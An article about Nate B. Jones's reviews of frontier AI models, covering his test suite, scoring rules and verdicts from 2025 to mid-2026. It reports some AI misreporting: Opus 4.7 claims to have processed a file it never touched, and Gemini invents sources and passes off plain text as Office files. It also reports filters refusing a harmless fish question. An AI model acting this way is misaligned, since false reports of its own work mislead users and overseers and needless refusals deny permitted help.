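# Nate B. Jones's reviews of frontier AI models

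## Who Nate B. Jones is and how the reviews are published

Nate B. Jones is a product leader turned commentator who reviews new AI models for people who want to use them at work. The reviews appear in a Substack newsletter, which Jones signs "Nate", and in daily videos. A podcast carries the audio from many of the videos. The reviews cover the main releases from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and occasionally models from smaller rivals.

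In the listing for his podcast, *AI News & Strategy Daily with Nate B. Jones*, Jones calls himself "a 20-year product leader, AI strategist, and your guide through the noise". A product leader decides what a software product should do and in what order a company builds it. The best-documented part of those 20 years is his time at Amazon. *Nate B. Jones*, a guest biography on the site of the business interview programme CXOTalk, lists him as Head of Product for Amazon Prime Video, responsible for the roadmap, data infrastructure and customer experience. The biography accompanying his 2025 CXOTalk interview, *Inside the AI Arms Race*, describes the customer-experience work more narrowly, as work on artwork that reached more than 200 million viewers. Before Amazon, Jones founded an e-commerce business and ran it without outside investors. Neither biography gives dates, and guests often supply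 such texts themselves, so the Amazon title still lacks independent confirmation.

Jones now advises companies, from start-ups to global banks, and has taught a course on the platform Maven. CXOTalk reported in 2025 that Jones had more than 250,000 TikTok followers. Its later, undated biography gives more than 450,000, along with more than 300,000 YouTube subscribers. *Nate's Substack*, a page in the newsletter directory Reletter, lists 401 issues on a daily schedule but no subscriber figure.

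Model reviews are a small part of this output. Of the 20 podcast episodes that Jones released between 13 May and 5 June 2026, one reviewed a new model. Most of the others covered how companies can use AI, including how to license it, what to build or buy, and how to check its output. CXOTalk similarly describes Jones as seeing the choice of model as "table stakes" and what a company builds around it as the more interesting question.

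### The vocabulary of the reviews

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. Laboratories advertise new models with benchmark results, but some close observers no longer trust those results to show which model is best. "Benchmarks have never been less useful for telling us which models are best," wrote the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. Mowshowitz's alternative is to use the models, collect reports from other users, and accept that those reports will contradict each other. Reviews like Jones's are reports of this kind.

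An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. Long tasks are hard because small error rates compound. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, a 50-step run has only about a 60% chance of finishing without a mistake. Results therefore depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, files, memory and a way to check its work. Personal Learnings' *Nate's Newsletter*, a reader's index of 164 issues, records that Jones explained this compounding in January 2026 and, two months later, cited a model that scored 78% in one harness and 42% in another.

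Users can also change how much a model reasons. In ChatGPT, thinking mode makes the model reason at length before it answers, while in auto mode the system chooses whether to do so. Anthropic announced its model Opus 4.8 together with an effort level for the Claude apps, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and during a task. At higher settings the model reasons more often and more deeply, but it answers more slowly and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. Opus 4.8 defaults to "high". A score therefore applies to a model at one setting in one harness, and two reviewers who name the same model may have tested rather different things.

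### From launch note to prompting guide

Jones's coverage of Google's Gemini 3, which began before the model's release, is an example of his publishing routine. By 17 November 2025, he had published a video titled *Gemini 3 Just Triggered The Biggest AI Reset Since 2022*. According to WordSpike's third-party summary of the same name (2025), Jones treated the coming model as the first state-of-the-art system from a company other than OpenAI. Google released it on Tuesday, 18 November, as Smith reported in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (2025).

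Three newsletter posts followed, listed consecutively in Nate's 2025 *Sitemap*. The first, *Gemini 3 Launches*, was a short note with a nine-minute video. In its subtitle on the *AI strategy* page, Nate offers "initial reflections on Google having the #1 model in the world" and urges readers to forget benchmarks. (The page dates the note 19 November, although the headline refers to launch day; the difference may be due to time zones.) Nate also promised more the next day in the headline. The second post, *I Tested Gemini 3 And It's The Real Deal*, gave the results of testing and included a prompt, or written instruction to a model, that readers could run to see what Gemini 3 meant for their own jobs. The third compared how to prompt Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1 and included a "meta-prompt", a prompt for writing other prompts.

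In that sequence, the ranking came before the published tests. A reader who saw only the launch note got a verdict, based on "initial reflections," about which model was the best in the world.

The pace of model releases partly explains this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November (Willison, 2025), less than a week after Gemini 3, and Jones had to start again. Other reviewers work under the same pressure. The newsletter Every had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, but the preview version did not quite work for its team. It then tested the public release for 24 hours before giving a "day-one verdict" in its *Vibe Check*.

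The routine can also start earlier and continue longer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Jones offered readers a 139-page prompting guide to prepare for it, then a 60-page one. The review used five real-world tests. Within weeks, Jones also published posts on why the model's reliability had slipped and on workarounds for the ten main complaints after launch, as well as one titled *23 Ways ChatGPT Still Sucks for Work*. The later posts are a better guide to Jones's considered view of a model than the first.

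Jones attaches prompts to nearly everything he publishes, and he explained why in the 2025 interview with CXOTalk. He said he had once expected prompting skill to lose its value, either because everyone would catch up or because models would get better at guessing what people meant. In his experience, neither had happened, and too few people were learning the skill for it to become common. On this view, a guide to prompting a new model is part of the review, as well as part of what subscribers pay for.

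In his Opus 4.5 video, transcribed in Learning Library's *Claude Opus 4.5 vs Gemini*, Jones says he often tries a model on real work, then talks through his findings on camera, and only then turns them into an article. The videos are therefore important for readers without a subscription. In this one, he describes a whole test and its results, though he refers viewers to the newsletter for the full write-up.

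The newsletter posts usually open free and then stop at a paywall. *Opus 4.8 scored 81 in my benchmark*, from around the start of June 2026, gives free readers the overall scores of seven models, the main reasons for the winner's lead, one task it lost, and Jones's advice against making it the default for everything. They cannot check the individual runs behind the scores. Subscribers get the test-by-test breakdown, the evidence on effort levels, a guide to which tool suits which work, four prompts and access to a Slack community. A seven-day trial opens the archive. Some material is reserved for a further tier called the Executive Circle. Jones occasionally releases a full analysis free, such as a November 2025 piece on a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

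### From workday tasks to blind comparisons

Through most of 2025, each review consisted of one tester trying a model on a handful of office tasks. For OpenAI's o3 Pro in June, Nate's *coding* page advertises a day of investigation and three side-by-side tests against the ordinary o3. The next day Jones published a dashboard that readers could adjust to their own priorities to choose among seven recent models. In July he ran five workflow tests on ChatGPT's agent mode. In September he reviewed Anthropic's Claude 4.5, which had turned 66 pages of notes into a slide deck in six minutes. The prompt packs published with the reviews also grew. The Opus 4.5 review came with 15 workflows, the GPT-5.2 review in December with 15 prompts, and a comparison of image models the same month with 82.

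The Opus 4.5 video shows most clearly how such a test worked. A reader who runs a Christmas tree business had handwritten shipping manifests and receipts that did not agree. They covered about 400 trees of five species, all counted in pencil tally marks. Jones gave the same images and instructions to five models and graded their answers against a rubric. The task was realistic and had a checkable answer, which many launch-week impressions lack. But the reader had already told Jones that only Opus 4.5 got it right, and Jones does not mention hiding which model wrote which answer. Such an expectation can affect how a person grades borderline answers, even with a rubric.

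The GPT-5.4 review addresses this weakness. In *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks and missed a question*, which a summary by Alex under the same title dates to 8 March 2026, Jones describes six structured evaluations against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The outputs were labelled with numbers instead of model names so that the judge could not tell which model had produced them, and a second person with AI experience checked the results. Jones contrasted this with "vibes" and "I tried it for an afternoon." The method is a real change from the day spent on o3 Pro nine months earlier, although the free opening of the article does not identify the judge or explain the scoring.

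By the Opus 4.8 review, Jones had made the comparison a standing one. He refers to "my current benchmark suite", a fixed set of tests with a strict average, and lists older and newer models on a single scale. He kept the prompts but reduced them to four.

### Income, access and headlines

Jones earns money from subscriptions and advisory work, and the reviews help sell the subscriptions. Each review's free opening ends with an offer to subscribe, and the podcast descriptions direct listeners to the newsletter for "deeper playbooks". This income gives Jones a reason to publish quickly and make each release sound important, but no obvious reason to prefer one laboratory's models to another's.

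Jones's headlines tend to use superlatives. In June 2025 one called o3 Pro "Easily The Best Model in the World". In October a headline ranked OpenAI's Codex best in the world at strategy, and in November ChatGPT 5.1 was named best at following instructions, a few days before Gemini 3 was named number one overall. Some of these claims are narrower than they look, and models overtook one another quickly that autumn. Other 2025 headlines were critical, calling GPT-5 Pro "Smarter and Worse at Once" and a set of OpenAI's own prompt templates "Useless". The text beneath the headlines tends to be more careful. In the Opus 4.5 video, Jones says that headlines now call every new model the best, and asks viewers not to come away thinking "Nate has told me the best model".

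Jones titled his Opus 4.5 article *I Tested Opus 4.5 Early*, which suggests he used the model before its public release. The title does not specify who provided access or on what terms, and the accompanying video does not mention early access. Every's Gemini 3 review, by contrast, opens with a sentence about its early access. A reviewer who depends on a company for early access might hesitate to offend it, but nothing published shows that Jones did.

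Jones also interviewed the head of engineering for OpenAI's Atlas browser in autumn 2025, a few weeks after grading the browser in a review. In May 2026 he interviewed the leader of OpenAI's data infrastructure engineering. The titles and descriptions label both as interviews. Nine days after the second interview appeared, Jones released the podcast episode announcing that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had won the benchmark, ten points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is some evidence that he was not simply trading praise for access. In the free openings of the GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 reviews, Jones neither discloses nor denies payments, free usage or other arrangements with the laboratories.

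After reporting that Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had done badly on the Christmas tree test, Jones told viewers, "I try not to talk about things I have terrible things to say about." Jones doesn't always follow this rule, and published two sharply critical pieces on Grok in July 2025. Still, when a model is missing from the reviews, readers can't tell whether Jones tried it and thought little of it or never tried it.

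Sustained published criticism of the reviews is hard to find. Readers have mostly produced condensed versions, including Alex's summary, a study guide to the GPT-5.4 video called *GPT-5.4 Let Mickey Mouse Into a Production Database. Nobody Noticed*, and the Personal Learnings index, whose compiler marked all 164 issues as worth keeping. These make paywalled work easier to access, but they report Jones's results without repeating his tests.

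## How the tests work and how they are scored

Jones's criteria lead him to test models mainly on whole jobs. In his Opus 4.8 review, he breaks the question "Which model is smartest?" into nine narrower ones: what the work is, how long it runs, what source material it needs, which tools the model can use, whether the model can inspect what it has made, whether it can keep track of its progress on long tasks, what it does when it is uncertain, how much supervision it needs, and what a failed run costs.

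In the tests, some of these questions become checks a grader can make, such as whether the files open, whether the same figure appears in the slides and the spreadsheet, and whether the model caught errors that Jones had planted in the data. The questions are not a marking scheme, because none has a weight and the cost of a failed run depends on the reader's business.

### Six blind evaluations

In March 2026 Jones compared GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in six evaluations, using the numbered outputs, independent judge and second reviewer described above. Someone who uses these models every day may still recognise their styles without seeing the names.

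Opus 4.6 won on writing. GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-5.2 but lost in both business and creative prose, and it imitated authors such as P. G. Wodehouse poorly. To test wordplay, Jones gave the models a dull JP Morgan financial presentation and asked them to find its funniest phrase, explain the pun and rewrite it. Opus 4.6 produced a pun that worked on three levels. GPT-5.4 wrote a competent rewrite, and Gemini made up its sources twice, according to the study guide *GPT-5.4 Let Mickey Mouse Into a Production Database*.

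GPT-5.4 did better with numbers. Asked to forecast the Seattle Seahawks' 2026 season, it estimated the team's strength from points scored and conceded and adjusted the ratings for the off-season. It then calculated a win probability for each game and combined these into a distribution of season win totals. Opus 4.6 used the simpler Bradley–Terry model, in which a team's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the two teams' combined strength. Jones found GPT-5.4's workbook more rigorous and Opus 4.6's tidier. He was judging their methods, since the season had not started in March and nobody could check the forecasts.

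The largest difference was between two settings of the same model, GPT-5.4, in an evaluation of factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). In thinking mode, the model tied for first place and gave the correct mass of the Higgs boson and closing price of Apple shares. The chapter summary *GPT-5.4 Let Mickey Mouse Into a Production Database* (2026) records that in auto mode it came last and answered a question about the 2025 Nobel prizes with the 2024 laureates. Alex's summary of Nate's article gives the drop as 2.0 to 2.5 points on a five-point scale and adds that the model never flagged its low confidence in auto mode. Jones considered this the most important of the six results because he estimated that 99% of users get auto mode by default.

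GPT-5.4 made the best-known error in the review even in thinking mode. Jones told each model that he needed to wash his car and that the car wash was 100 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. GPT-5.4 wrote a careful essay recommending that he walk. Jones quotes Claude's reply as "Drive. You need the car at the carwash." Gemini also got it right.

Jones opened the review with the car wash question, a single prompt, and he knew which model he was asking. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one wrong answer shows that GPT-5.4 can make this mistake, but not how often it does.

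### The data migration test

The data migration test is separate, though it also uses an imaginary car wash business. Jones has called it the digital shoebox, Splash Bros and, most recently, Car Wash Operations. He gives a model 465 files and asks it to turn them into a clean database in one attempt. The files include spreadsheets in three layouts, contact cards, scanned receipts (some handwritten) and a corrupted data file. The model must list the files, design the database, extract and merge the records, report what it did, and build a screen where a person can review doubtful cases.

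Jones planted errors, known as canaries, to see whether a model would catch them. They include customers called "Mickey Mouse", "Test Customer" and "Asdf Asdf", and a $25,000 payment for a car wash. There are also duplicate customers, misspelled names, clashing service codes, and orders from Terrence Blackwood, who has no customer record.

Neither model produced a database that was safe to use. GPT-5.4 processed 461 of the 465 files (99.1%) in 56 minutes, but its database included false records such as Mickey Mouse and the $25,000 car wash. It also counted 278 customers instead of the correct 176, and raised 394 flags for human attention without sorting them. Opus 4.6 took 15 minutes and raised 19 usable flags, but it covered only 75% of the files because it skipped the Excel ones instead of installing a small software library.

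Opus 4.7 also let the fakes through. In *Opus 4.7 is smarter, more literal, and quietly more expensive*, Jones says he spent four days on the release, including migration runs against GPT-5.4. The details come from two machine-written summaries of his video, both of which misname GPT-5.4 as GPT-4o. According to *Directed Optimizations Deliver Persistence and Coding Wins, But Not Uniformly*, Opus 4.7 finished in 33 minutes and built the better review screen. But it missed two files and reported one as processed when it had never touched it. Jones considered the false report worse than an ordinary omission because a user who cannot trust a model's report of its own work has to check everything.

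For this comparison, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 graded their own work and each other's. *Targeted Upgrades in Persistence and Coding Outweigh Uniform Gains* describes a seven-part rubric with marks out of five. Opus 4.7 gave itself 3.5 and gave 3.6 to GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 gave itself 3.1 and gave 2.7 to Opus 4.7. Both graders put GPT-5.4's work first. Its average was 3.35 and Opus 4.7's was 3.1, a difference that the summary treats as noise. The marks varied more by grader than by model. Opus 4.7 marked its own work 0.8 higher than GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.4's work 0.5 higher.

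GPT-5.5 was the first model to reject the planted customers and the $25,000 payment. In *ChatGPT 5.5 scored 87 where the next best model scored 67*, Jones wrote that it had "cleared the canary check for the first time", but warned that its database was still not safe for production. It did worse than GPT-5.4 in some respects. *GPT-5.5 Masters Tasks That Broke Prior Models*, a machine-written summary of the video, lists a missing column for service codes, 29 unstandardised payment statuses and a regular customer record for Terrence Blackwood, whose orders should have gone to a person for review.

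The same summary gives GPT-5.5's customer count as 186 out of 192, but in March the correct total was 176. Either Jones revised the answer key or one of the summaries has the number wrong, so the two reviews' customer counts are not comparable.

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 then scored 86 out of 100, far ahead of any earlier model. On his score card, Jones credits it with rejecting the fakes, holding back Blackwood's orders, flagging the service-code conflict and merging the misspelled names. It also recorded which source file each job and payment came from. However, when a scanned receipt covered several services, it sometimes entered the full amount for each one. This was one of its remaining faults, and it could be expensive because it would overstate how much the business had billed.

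### The fixed suite

By June 2026 the migration test was one of four tasks in *Nate's AI Benchmark Suite*, a public set of score cards. The other three were Dingo, Brick and Artemis II.

The Dingo test requires a model to produce 23 files from a single prompt, including a board presentation, spreadsheets with working formulas, a dashboard and a risk assessment. The files are for the launch of an automated litter box for dingoes, sold by an Alaskan start-up whose subsidiary imports the animals. The machine-written summary *GPT-5.5 Raises Floor for Messy Real Work* explains that the absurdity is deliberate. To do well, the model has to notice that few people can legally keep a dingo, that Alaska is an odd place to sell to those who do, and that the company's own imports would create some of its demand. It then has to limit the market to qualified owners and keep its figures consistent across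 all the files.

Weaker models failed in more basic ways. Jones's card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) records that eight of the model's Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files were web pages or plain text with the wrong file extension. The model scored 38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered every file in a valid format and scored 52. The card *Sonnet 4.6* (2026) notes that the model's sources included only one web address, its legal analysis was thin and it left supplied images unused.

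The Brick test requires four LEGO models, each with a parts list and an animated assembly guide that runs in a browser. The largest is a 1,000-piece airship. Opus 4.8 scored 82 after automatic checks of the structures and piece counts and a review of screenshots. Those checks can miss designs that don't hold together. BrickAGI, a separate benchmark of LEGO design, began after its developers found that designs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used only real parts but fell apart on a table, because the pieces touched at the edges without locking together. Jones acknowledges on his card that the Opus 4.8 models may not be buildable either, so the 82 reflects how convincing the kits look on a screen.

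The Artemis II task asks for a fact sheet and an interactive 3D visualisation of NASA's crewed flight around the Moon. The model has to get the facts right from good sources and show the difficult moments, such as the rocket's stages separating and the capsule re-entering the atmosphere. GPT-5.5 leads with 79, followed by Opus 4.8 with 76. Accuracy seems to have counted for more than appearance, since Opus 4.7 scored only 60 although Jones thought its visuals were better than those of Opus 4.8.

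All four tasks use the strict score, which deducts marks for missed canaries, broken sources, physically implausible builds and faked mission scenes. Some failures also cap the score, however good the rest of the run is. The card *GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that on Car Wash Operations, GPT-5.5 found all 465 files, kept good records of where its data came from, and produced the same counts when the process ran again. But it missed at least three of the main canaries, which capped its score at 55. The cards chart up to eleven qualities for each run, from following instructions to speed, but give no formula for combining them, so readers can see why a run lost marks but cannot recalculate the total.

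### What the averages compare

The suite's headline figure for each model is the plain average of its strict scores. Not every model has attempted every task.

| Model | Dingo | Car Wash | Brick | Artemis II | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 86 | 82 | 76 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 55 | – | 79 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62 | 51 | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54 | 48 | – | 60 | 54 |
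| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | – | – | – | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 51 | – | – | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | – | – | – | 38 |

Only 17 of the 28 possible results exist, and three of the seven models have a single score. Sonnet 4.6 ranks one point above GPT-5.4, but that gap is meaningless because Sonnet 4.6 only wrote the dingo business plan and GPT-5.4 only cleaned up the car wash data.

The comparison at the top is sounder. Opus 4.8's four scores total 324, an average of 81. GPT-5.5's three scores total 212, an average of 70.7, rounded to 71. GPT-5.5's average excludes Brick because GPT-5.5 built only the rover, one of the four models. Without Brick, Opus 4.8's average is 80.7, so it still leads by ten points on the three shared tasks.

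Nearly all of that lead comes from Car Wash, where Opus 4.8 is 31 points ahead. It is two points ahead on Dingo and three behind on Artemis II. Without Car Wash, GPT-5.5 would lead by half a point, 78.5 to 78. A reader with messy business records to sort out has good reason to take the ten-point lead seriously, but for someone who mainly needs reports and presentations, the two models are about level on these tests.

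### How 87 became 78

Jones based the headline of his GPT-5.5 review on the Dingo test, where GPT-5.5 scored 87.3 and the next best model, Opus 4.7, scored 67.0. Under the strict rules, those scores fall to 78 and 54. Sonnet 4.6 drops from 65 to 52, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 50 to 38. The rescoring supports the original verdict, since the order stays the same and GPT-5.5's lead grows from about 20 points to 24. But GPT-5.5's original score from the spring and Opus 4.8's 80 from June are on different scales, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that Opus 4.8 did worse on Dingo.

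Jones still publishes the older marks as legacy scores, so readers can see the effect of the new rules. On the legacy scale, the two leaders tie on Dingo at 87. Across the three shared tasks, Opus 4.8 leads by about five legacy points, half its lead under strict scoring. (GPT-5.5's card gives a legacy average of 81, although its three legacy marks average 80.) Most of the change is again in Car Wash, where the new rules lowered Opus 4.8's score by three points and GPT-5.5's by 19.

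The meaning of a canary also seems to have widened. GPT-5.5 "cleared the canary check" in Jones's review, but its later card lists three or more missed primary canaries, apparently from the same run. The review counted fake customers and payments, while the strict rules also count Blackwood's orders, the service-code conflict and unstandardised department codes. As a result, GPT-5.5 scores only four points more than GPT-5.4, even though it kept Mickey Mouse out and GPT-5.4 did not.

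The stricter rules are defensible, because a business would care about those errors and marks in the high eighties left little room for better models to score higher. Jones also applied the rules to old and new models alike. However, he introduced them after seeing how the earlier models had failed, and the first new model to win under them benefited from the change. The result may still be right, but it would be stronger evidence if he had fixed the rules beforehand.

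### Single runs and missing records

The suite's main strengths are that its tasks resemble paid work and that someone opened the files. A grader who read only the models' own reports would have missed the fake PowerPoint files and the spreadsheet that Opus 4.7 never processed.

Its main weakness is that each card describes only one run per task, and the public pages don't mention repeats. Results on the migration test seem to vary between runs. GPT-5.4 processed 461 files in 56 minutes in March, but according to the summary of the Opus 4.7 video, the same model processed all 465 in 53 minutes. With single runs, the gaps of two and three points on Dingo and Artemis II could easily be chance. The 31-point gap on Car Wash is less likely to be chance, although a few decisions about particular records helped trigger the cap.

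Other testers take the opposite approach. In *Claude Fable 5*, 3h4x (2026) compared two Claude models on ten small tasks, ran each task three times per model, and graded the 60 answers with code. Repeating the tasks reveals inconsistency, and grading with code keeps a grader's taste out of the scores, but code cannot easily judge whether a board presentation is good. Jones could repeat his tasks too. Opus 4.8 needed about two hours and 50 minutes for all four, so two more rounds would take under six hours of the model's time, though inspecting the extra files would take longer.

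The Dingo cards for GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all list the missing transcript of the run as grounds for a cap, so these models may have lost marks for the tester's record-keeping. GPT-5.5 also lost marks on its Artemis II card over a mileage figure that NASA updated on 7 May 2026. The model's runs date from 23 April onwards, and if this one came before the update, no model could have given the right number.

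The claim on the suite's front page that "the only variable is the model" is overstated. Opus 4.8 ran at extra-high effort, while GPT-5.5's card lists no effort level and covers runs over several weeks. The cards also don't mention the numbered outputs and independent judge of the March evaluations. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts by repeating the tests. *GPT-5.5 is the strongest model for complex execution*, a machine-written note on the review, points out that this would require Jones to release the suite or others to build an equivalent. His videos and cards already name many of the traps, which could end up in a future model's training data or web search results.

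The standings also stop at 4 June 2026, when the newest model listed was Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 five days later. In his 6 July video *This time … the rumors are true*, Jones (2026) called it a genuine jump in capability. The video's written summary gives no suite score, and it is unclear whether Jones has run the four tasks on Fable 5 or any model released since.

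## What Jones concluded about each release, and what other testers found

Jones's published verdicts began before the benchmark suite and continued after it. Most appeared within days of a release, as did most of the outside reviews worth comparing them with. Agreement between two reviewers in a model's first week is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have read the same published scores and tried the same showy tasks. Whether people still use a model a month or two later is a better test, but far fewer reviewers report it.

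### The 2025 verdicts

In July 2025 Jones noted that Grok 4 ranked first on benchmarks but 66th among real-world users. A gap that wide suggests the benchmarks measured something users did not much want, although users can also vote for a pleasant style over a correct answer.

GPT-5 followed in August. Jones gave it five deliberately adversarial tests, including one that required it to reconcile three data files containing duplicates, mixed currencies and a malicious database command. According to Learning Library's *ChatGPT‑5 Review*, he described GPT-5 in his launch video as a "model router" that passes each request to one of several specialised models. He also relayed OpenAI's claim that it gave better health advice, but said he was not medically qualified to verify this.

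A day after the written review, Jones published an essay on why GPT-5 had become unreliable. According to Personal Learnings, he wrote that automatic switching between models had failed on launch day and that many users wanted the older GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, doubled usage limits and began showing which model had answered. Those changes are good confirmation of his criticism, since OpenAI had a strong incentive to deny it.

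GPT-5 Pro, the $200-a-month version, runs several chains of reasoning in parallel. In *The $200 AI That's Too Smart to Use*, Jones recommended it for scientific research, financial modelling and legal due diligence. He argued that the same design weakened the model's personality and gave attackers more to exploit.

Jones told readers of his Gemini 3 launch note to forget benchmarks, but he relied heavily on them. He cited a jump from 1–2% to about 23% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and a score of about 73% on reading computer screens, roughly twice that of Anthropic's Sonnet. He concluded that Gemini 3 was the clear leader and that the lead would keep changing. The team at Every was less enthusiastic, calling the model "a solid, dependable upgrade" and liking it best for building interfaces and small apps. Within a week Anthropic had released Opus 4.5, which beat Gemini 3 on Jones's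 Christmas tree test.

Jones valued Opus 4.5 mainly for its ability to keep working on long tasks. With Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, a 20-slide presentation could fill the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, before the slides were done. In the transcript published by Learning Library, he says Opus 4.5 stayed on task longer, both in ordinary chat and in Anthropic's coding tool. In April 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had seemed to him to lead on practical knowledge work for several months, and that he had only "checked in on" ChatGPT during that time.

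Jones made a bigger claim about GPT-5.2 in December, saying it was the first generally available model to which a user could hand several hours' worth of work. He gave it 10,000 rows of data and got back a coherent presentation after 20 to 40 minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz gave a narrower verdict in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, and warned that OpenAI's benchmark results did not show how large the upgrade would be in practice. The two views are compatible, since few people have a job that large to delegate on a given day.

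### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

In February 2026, Jones described Opus 4.6 as a phase change and the biggest jump he had covered. His evidence was mostly other people's work. Sixteen agents had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for $20,000. The model had found more than 500 serious security flaws in code that people had already reviewed. At the Japanese company Rakuten, it had closed 13 issues in a day and routed 12 more to the right people. These are substantial achievements, but Anthropic and a customer chose which ones to publicise. Jones's own tests a month later had more mixed results. Opus 4.6 won on writing but skipped the Excel files in the data migration.

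Later in February he praised Gemini 3.1 Pro for a large gain in reasoning at a low price. It went on to score 38 in his suite, mainly because it produced fake Office files, which showed that a model can reason well and still fail to deliver a usable spreadsheet.

Jones found GPT-5.4 the most interesting model of the spring but not the best. He thought it strong at quantitative modelling and file processing, and weak at writing and product judgment. Mowshowitz, in the review discussed earlier, called it a substantial upgrade. They differ partly because Mowshowitz was comparing GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's previous model, while Jones was ranking it against Claude and Gemini.

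His April review of Opus 4.7 distinguished three changes. The model was more capable, especially at coding, reading images and persisting with a task. It also took instructions more literally, so vague prompts that used to work could now fail. It cost more to run, although Anthropic had not changed its prices.

Part of the extra cost came from Opus 4.7's new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which are fragments often shorter than a word. AI companies charge by the token, and Jones reported that the same text could come to as many as 47% more tokens. At an unchanged price per token, a document that used to cost $1.00 to process could cost up to $1.47. The model also determined how much to reason, which could add tokens that a user had not planned for. Jones also found it weaker than its predecessor at web research, so a company that switched to Opus 4.7 for its coding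 could pay more and get worse research.

### GPT-5.5 changes Jones's default

Jones had been going to Opus 4.7 first, but by the end of April he was calling it a "bridge" release and GPT-5.5 the best model in the world, according to *GPT-5.5 Masters Tasks That Broke Prior Models*. He wrote that no release had impressed him so much in a while, and that he would now "have to invent reasons" not to start serious work with GPT-5.5.

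Jones credited the tools around GPT-5.5 as well as the model. GPT-5.5 could work with files and code through OpenAI's Codex, operate a computer, and came with a new image generator. But he considered its database work unsafe for production, and he still preferred Claude for visual design from scratch.

*GPT-5.5 Raises Floor for Messy Real Work* quotes Jones as saying that leaders who test GPT-5.5 on easy tasks will find small differences and be right, "but only about the wrong category of work." The argument is plausible, since every leading model can now summarise an email. But it also makes his verdict harder to refute, because he can always tell people who notice little difference to try a harder task.

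Every's results support Jones's conclusion about this release. On its Senior Engineer benchmark, a set of demanding programming tasks marked out of 100, GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. Jones also found GPT-5.5 ahead, by 20 points, on his Dingo business package. The agreement is useful because the tasks have little in common.

### Opus 4.8, and why the top score was not enough

Five weeks later, Opus 4.8 came first in Jones's suite with 81, ten points ahead of GPT-5.5. Jones attributed this to better handling of sources, better judgment about messy data and more correction of its own mistakes. He called it one of the best models available and said he would use it "aggressively for some work", but that he still reached for Codex with GPT-5.5.

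Other testers saw a much smaller lead than Jones's ten points, which came almost entirely from the car wash data. Every gave Opus 4.8 a 63 and GPT-5.5 a 62. Opus 4.8 also led by about one point on the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Jones's advice to keep using both models therefore fits the outside results better than his headline score does. Every's scores do confirm that Opus 4.8 was far better than Opus 4.7, whose score it nearly doubled.

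Part of his caution came from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Opus 4.8 did worse at maximum effort than at high effort, and worse than Opus 4.7 at both settings. Jones wrote that he kept coming back to this result, and he used it to warn subscribers about an "effort-level trap", in which a user sets reasoning effort to maximum for a long job and pays more for a worse result.

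Jones had described one possible cause in a December 2025 piece on long-running agents. Everything a model writes during a job adds to the text it must later work from, so longer deliberation can make the important facts harder for it to pick out. It is unknown whether that happened in the vending machine runs. The result is a good reason to try a lower effort setting on long jobs, but it comes from a single simulated business. Jones's own test suite can't settle the question, because he published Opus 4.8's scores at only one effort level.

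### The disagreement over Gemini 3.5 Flash

Jones and Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, reached opposite conclusions about Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It ranked ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Mercor's benchmark for agents. Jones gave it 56, 15 points behind GPT-5.5 and 25 behind Opus 4.8.

The choice of tasks could explain much of the gap with GPT-5.5. Gemini scored 51 on the car wash data, close to GPT-5.5's 55, but trailed by 16 points on the Dingo package, which has 23 separate files, and by 25 on the Artemis II visualisation. Mercor draws its tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, which don't need spacecraft animations. A model that is good at finding the right figure in a large set of documents, but poor at design and at keeping 23 files consistent, could lead Mercor's ranking and trail in Jones's.

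This explanation works less well for Opus 4.8, which beat Gemini by 35 points on the car wash data. Scoring may matter more in that comparison, because a benchmark that counts separate completed tasks would penalize missed canaries less than Jones's strict rules do. Jones also tested Gemini once per task, in a fast mode. Someone choosing a model for legal or financial research has good reason to try Gemini 3.5 Flash despite its score of 56.

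### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, days after Jones's Opus 4.8 review. This time the first-day reactions were close to unanimous. In Every's testing, it scored 91 on the Senior Engineer benchmark, 28 points above Opus 4.8. After five and a half hours with the model, Willison (2026) called it "something of a beast" in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* and had trouble finding tasks it could not do, but also described it as slow and expensive. Jones agreed that it was the best model and costly. In the July video, Jones conceded that people were tired of hearing about the "best model ever", but made an exception for this one.

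Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it over a jailbreak, a way of getting around its safeguards, as *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* recounts. When the model came back, Osmani, a software engineer, saw its overly sensitive filters send a question about a favourite lobe-finned fish to the weaker Opus model, apparently because the question involved biology. He expected Anthropic to relax the filters quickly.

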